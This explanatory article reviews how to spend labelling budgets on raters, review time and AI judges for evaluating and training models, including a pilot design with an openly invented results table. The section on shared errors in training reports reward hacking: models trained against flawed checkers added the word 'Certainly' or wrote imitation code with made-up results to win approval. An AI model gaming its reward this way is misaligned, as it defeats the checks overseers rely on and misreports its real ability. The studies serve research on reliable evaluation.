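In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google reached a different answer for some purposes. Using a simulation fitted to five real datasets, they compared a model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's with a deliberately degraded one. They varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

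| Dataset | Scored against the majority answer | Scored against the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
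| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) use these results to advise developers to usually buy more items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority. They say that developers who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible at a fixed budget.

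Few developers would trust the tests with the most raters per item, because they contain so few items. With 1,000 labels and 120 raters per item, the test contains only eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters cover a single tweet. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters for the full spread of answers fell to between one and eight. They also haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

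The majority column is usually the relevant one when raters judge whether AI outputs are correct, because their disagreements mostly reflect mistakes. If they are instead judging whether a joke is offensive, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure, and a single label per item hides it.

Raters also carry habits, such as strictness, from item to item, so 500 labels from five people hold less information than 500 from a hundred. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added these habits to a simulation and found that reliable tests needed larger budgets. The best number of raters per item also rose, from 40 to 100 on the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments.

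AI judges can share errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges amount to about two effective votes. A standard formula for the number of effective votes is K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges give two effective votes when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above about 2.3.

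### Long reviews for a few items

A developer can also give every item a quick check and spend most of the time on the doubtful ones. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes such a system for labelling online shop listings. For each listing, the system estimates whether a quick AI answer will do, whether the AI should reason at length, or whether both are likely to fail. People review the listings where both are likely to fail, up to a fixed budget. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), earlier work in which people relabelled only the AI's least confident answers reported cost savings of 50% to 96%.

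The benefit of reviewing selected outputs for longer depends on how well the system picks out mistakes. Suppose a quick pass over 1,000 outputs leaves 100 wrong labels, and the developer has another 2,000 minutes, enough to spend two more minutes on every output or 20 minutes on each of 100 outputs. If the 100 selected outputs include 60 of the wrong labels and reviewers correct 80% of those, they fix 48 errors. If the selection is no better than chance, it includes only ten wrong labels, and reviewers correct eight.

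The main weakness of this method is that it misses confident mistakes shared by all the AI judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement within a panel of AI judges can reveal errors specific to one judge, but not an error they all share. A random sample of undisputed items should therefore get the long review as well. That sample is also needed to estimate the overall error rate, since the disputed items are harder than average.

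*Metric Match* selects items for another purpose, which is to estimate accurately, from a few human scores, how closely an AI judge follows human opinion. The best items for that are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong.

Reviewers can also rely on the AI label they are shown. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a study in which seeing AI labels made people more confident and shifted their answers towards the AI's, but didn't make them faster. In the paper's own design, reviewers see two conflicting outputs, so they can't simply accept a single suggestion.

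### Why shared errors matter more in training

An error that judges share on 5% of outputs can shift a measurement by at most five percentage points. If a developer trains a model on the same judgements, the model can learn to produce more of the outputs that judges wrongly approve, which raises the share of misjudged outputs above 5%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding errors to an automatic checker while training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker flipped some rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good as without the errors. The same happened when it rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

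Consistent false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", a model mostly added the word to otherwise valid reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first.

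Random errors are sometimes harmful. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one model still scored 72% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of its training questions were flipped, against 76% without errors, but another collapsed at 30%. The checkers in these experiments were programs, so the exact figures don't apply to people. But a reward model trained on human choices also averages out one labeller's slips and learns what most labellers choose, including the mistakes they share. Wen and colleagues' judges accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF, as we would expect if labellers tended to accept the same wrong answers.

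When labels are used to train a model, the best kind to buy can also depend on the budget. For estimating a rate, a label that costs a tenth as much as a perfect one is the better buy whenever its accuracy is above about 66%, whatever the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained models on a mix of $1 high-quality labels and 10-cent weak ones. With budgets up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between $256 and $1,024 a mix was best, and above $1,024 it was best to buy only high-quality labels. A plausible reason is that a model with plenty of examples starts to learn the weak labels' consistent mistakes.

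Automated labels cause the same measurement problem when they contain many false positives. In *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, large numbers of labels from an AI judge could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

### How long people can keep judging

Longer judgements are also more tiring. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five people look for unstated premises and conclusions in tweets. After training, annotators annotated about 7.5 tweets an hour, or one every eight minutes. Most found more than two hours a day excruciating, and they consistently reported that their capacity and work quality fell significantly after that.

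Labelling all 1,482 tweets would take 198 hours, or 99 working days at two hours a day, which is longer than the four-month campaign. Only one of the five annotators labelled the whole set. The other four labelled part of it, and two of them also reviewed their colleagues' labels, which the team found considerably easier than labelling from scratch.

The two-hour limit comes from the annotators' own reports, not from measured accuracy, and people might tolerate a simpler task for longer. A developer who plans on eight hours of difficult judging per person per day should still expect poor labels in the afternoon. Shuffling the items differently for each person also helps, because if everyone judges them in the same order, mistakes from fatigue all fall on the last items and become shared errors.

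### Planning from a pilot

A small pilot can show whether to buy time, raters or expertise.

1. **Choose about 200 items with reliable answers.** Planted errors, program tests and careful expert audits can all supply them. The items should come from the current model, because judges may miss more of a stronger model's mistakes.
2. **Set three time limits**, such as one, three and ten minutes. Two people judge each item at each limit, and nobody sees an item twice. Assign people and limits at random. With 200 items this takes about 93 hours of judging.
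3. **Start with a few practice items and discard the results.** Kamali and colleagues' visitors called 63% of images fake at first, a lean that shrank after only a few images.
4. **Split the errors.** Let w be the share of judgements that are wrong and b the share of items on which both judges are wrong. Suppose that everyone gets a share s of the items wrong, and that judges make independent errors at a rate e on the rest. Then e = (w − b)/(1 − w) and s = 1 − (1 − w)/(1 − e).

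The split is crude, since real items don't fall neatly into two groups, but it shows which kind of error extra time removes. These are invented results:

| Time limit | Wrong judgements (w) | Both judges wrong (b) | Independent error rate (e) | Shared errors (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 36% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 minutes | 26% | 19% | 9% | 18% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Increasing judging time from one minute to three mainly removes independent errors, which extra raters could also have removed. Increasing it from three minutes to ten removes errors that raters share, so adding raters would not have had the same effect. With 200 items, the drop in shared errors from 18% to 6% is probably real, but the drop from 20% to 18% could easily be chance.

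5. **Allocate the budget according to the use.** If each judgement has a minute of overhead, three minutes gives the most information per minute for estimating a rate, with one label per item. For labelling individual items correctly, ten minutes is better. A vote of nine three-minute judges would take 36 minutes per item and still be wrong on about 18% of items, while a vote of three ten-minute judges would take 33 minutes and be wrong on about 8%. For training, the developer should also read through the remaining shared errors and look for a pattern that a model could exploit.

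If shared errors stay level at all three limits, the developer should spend the money on experts, better tools or outputs that are easier to check. The pilot is worth repeating whenever the model changes much. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.
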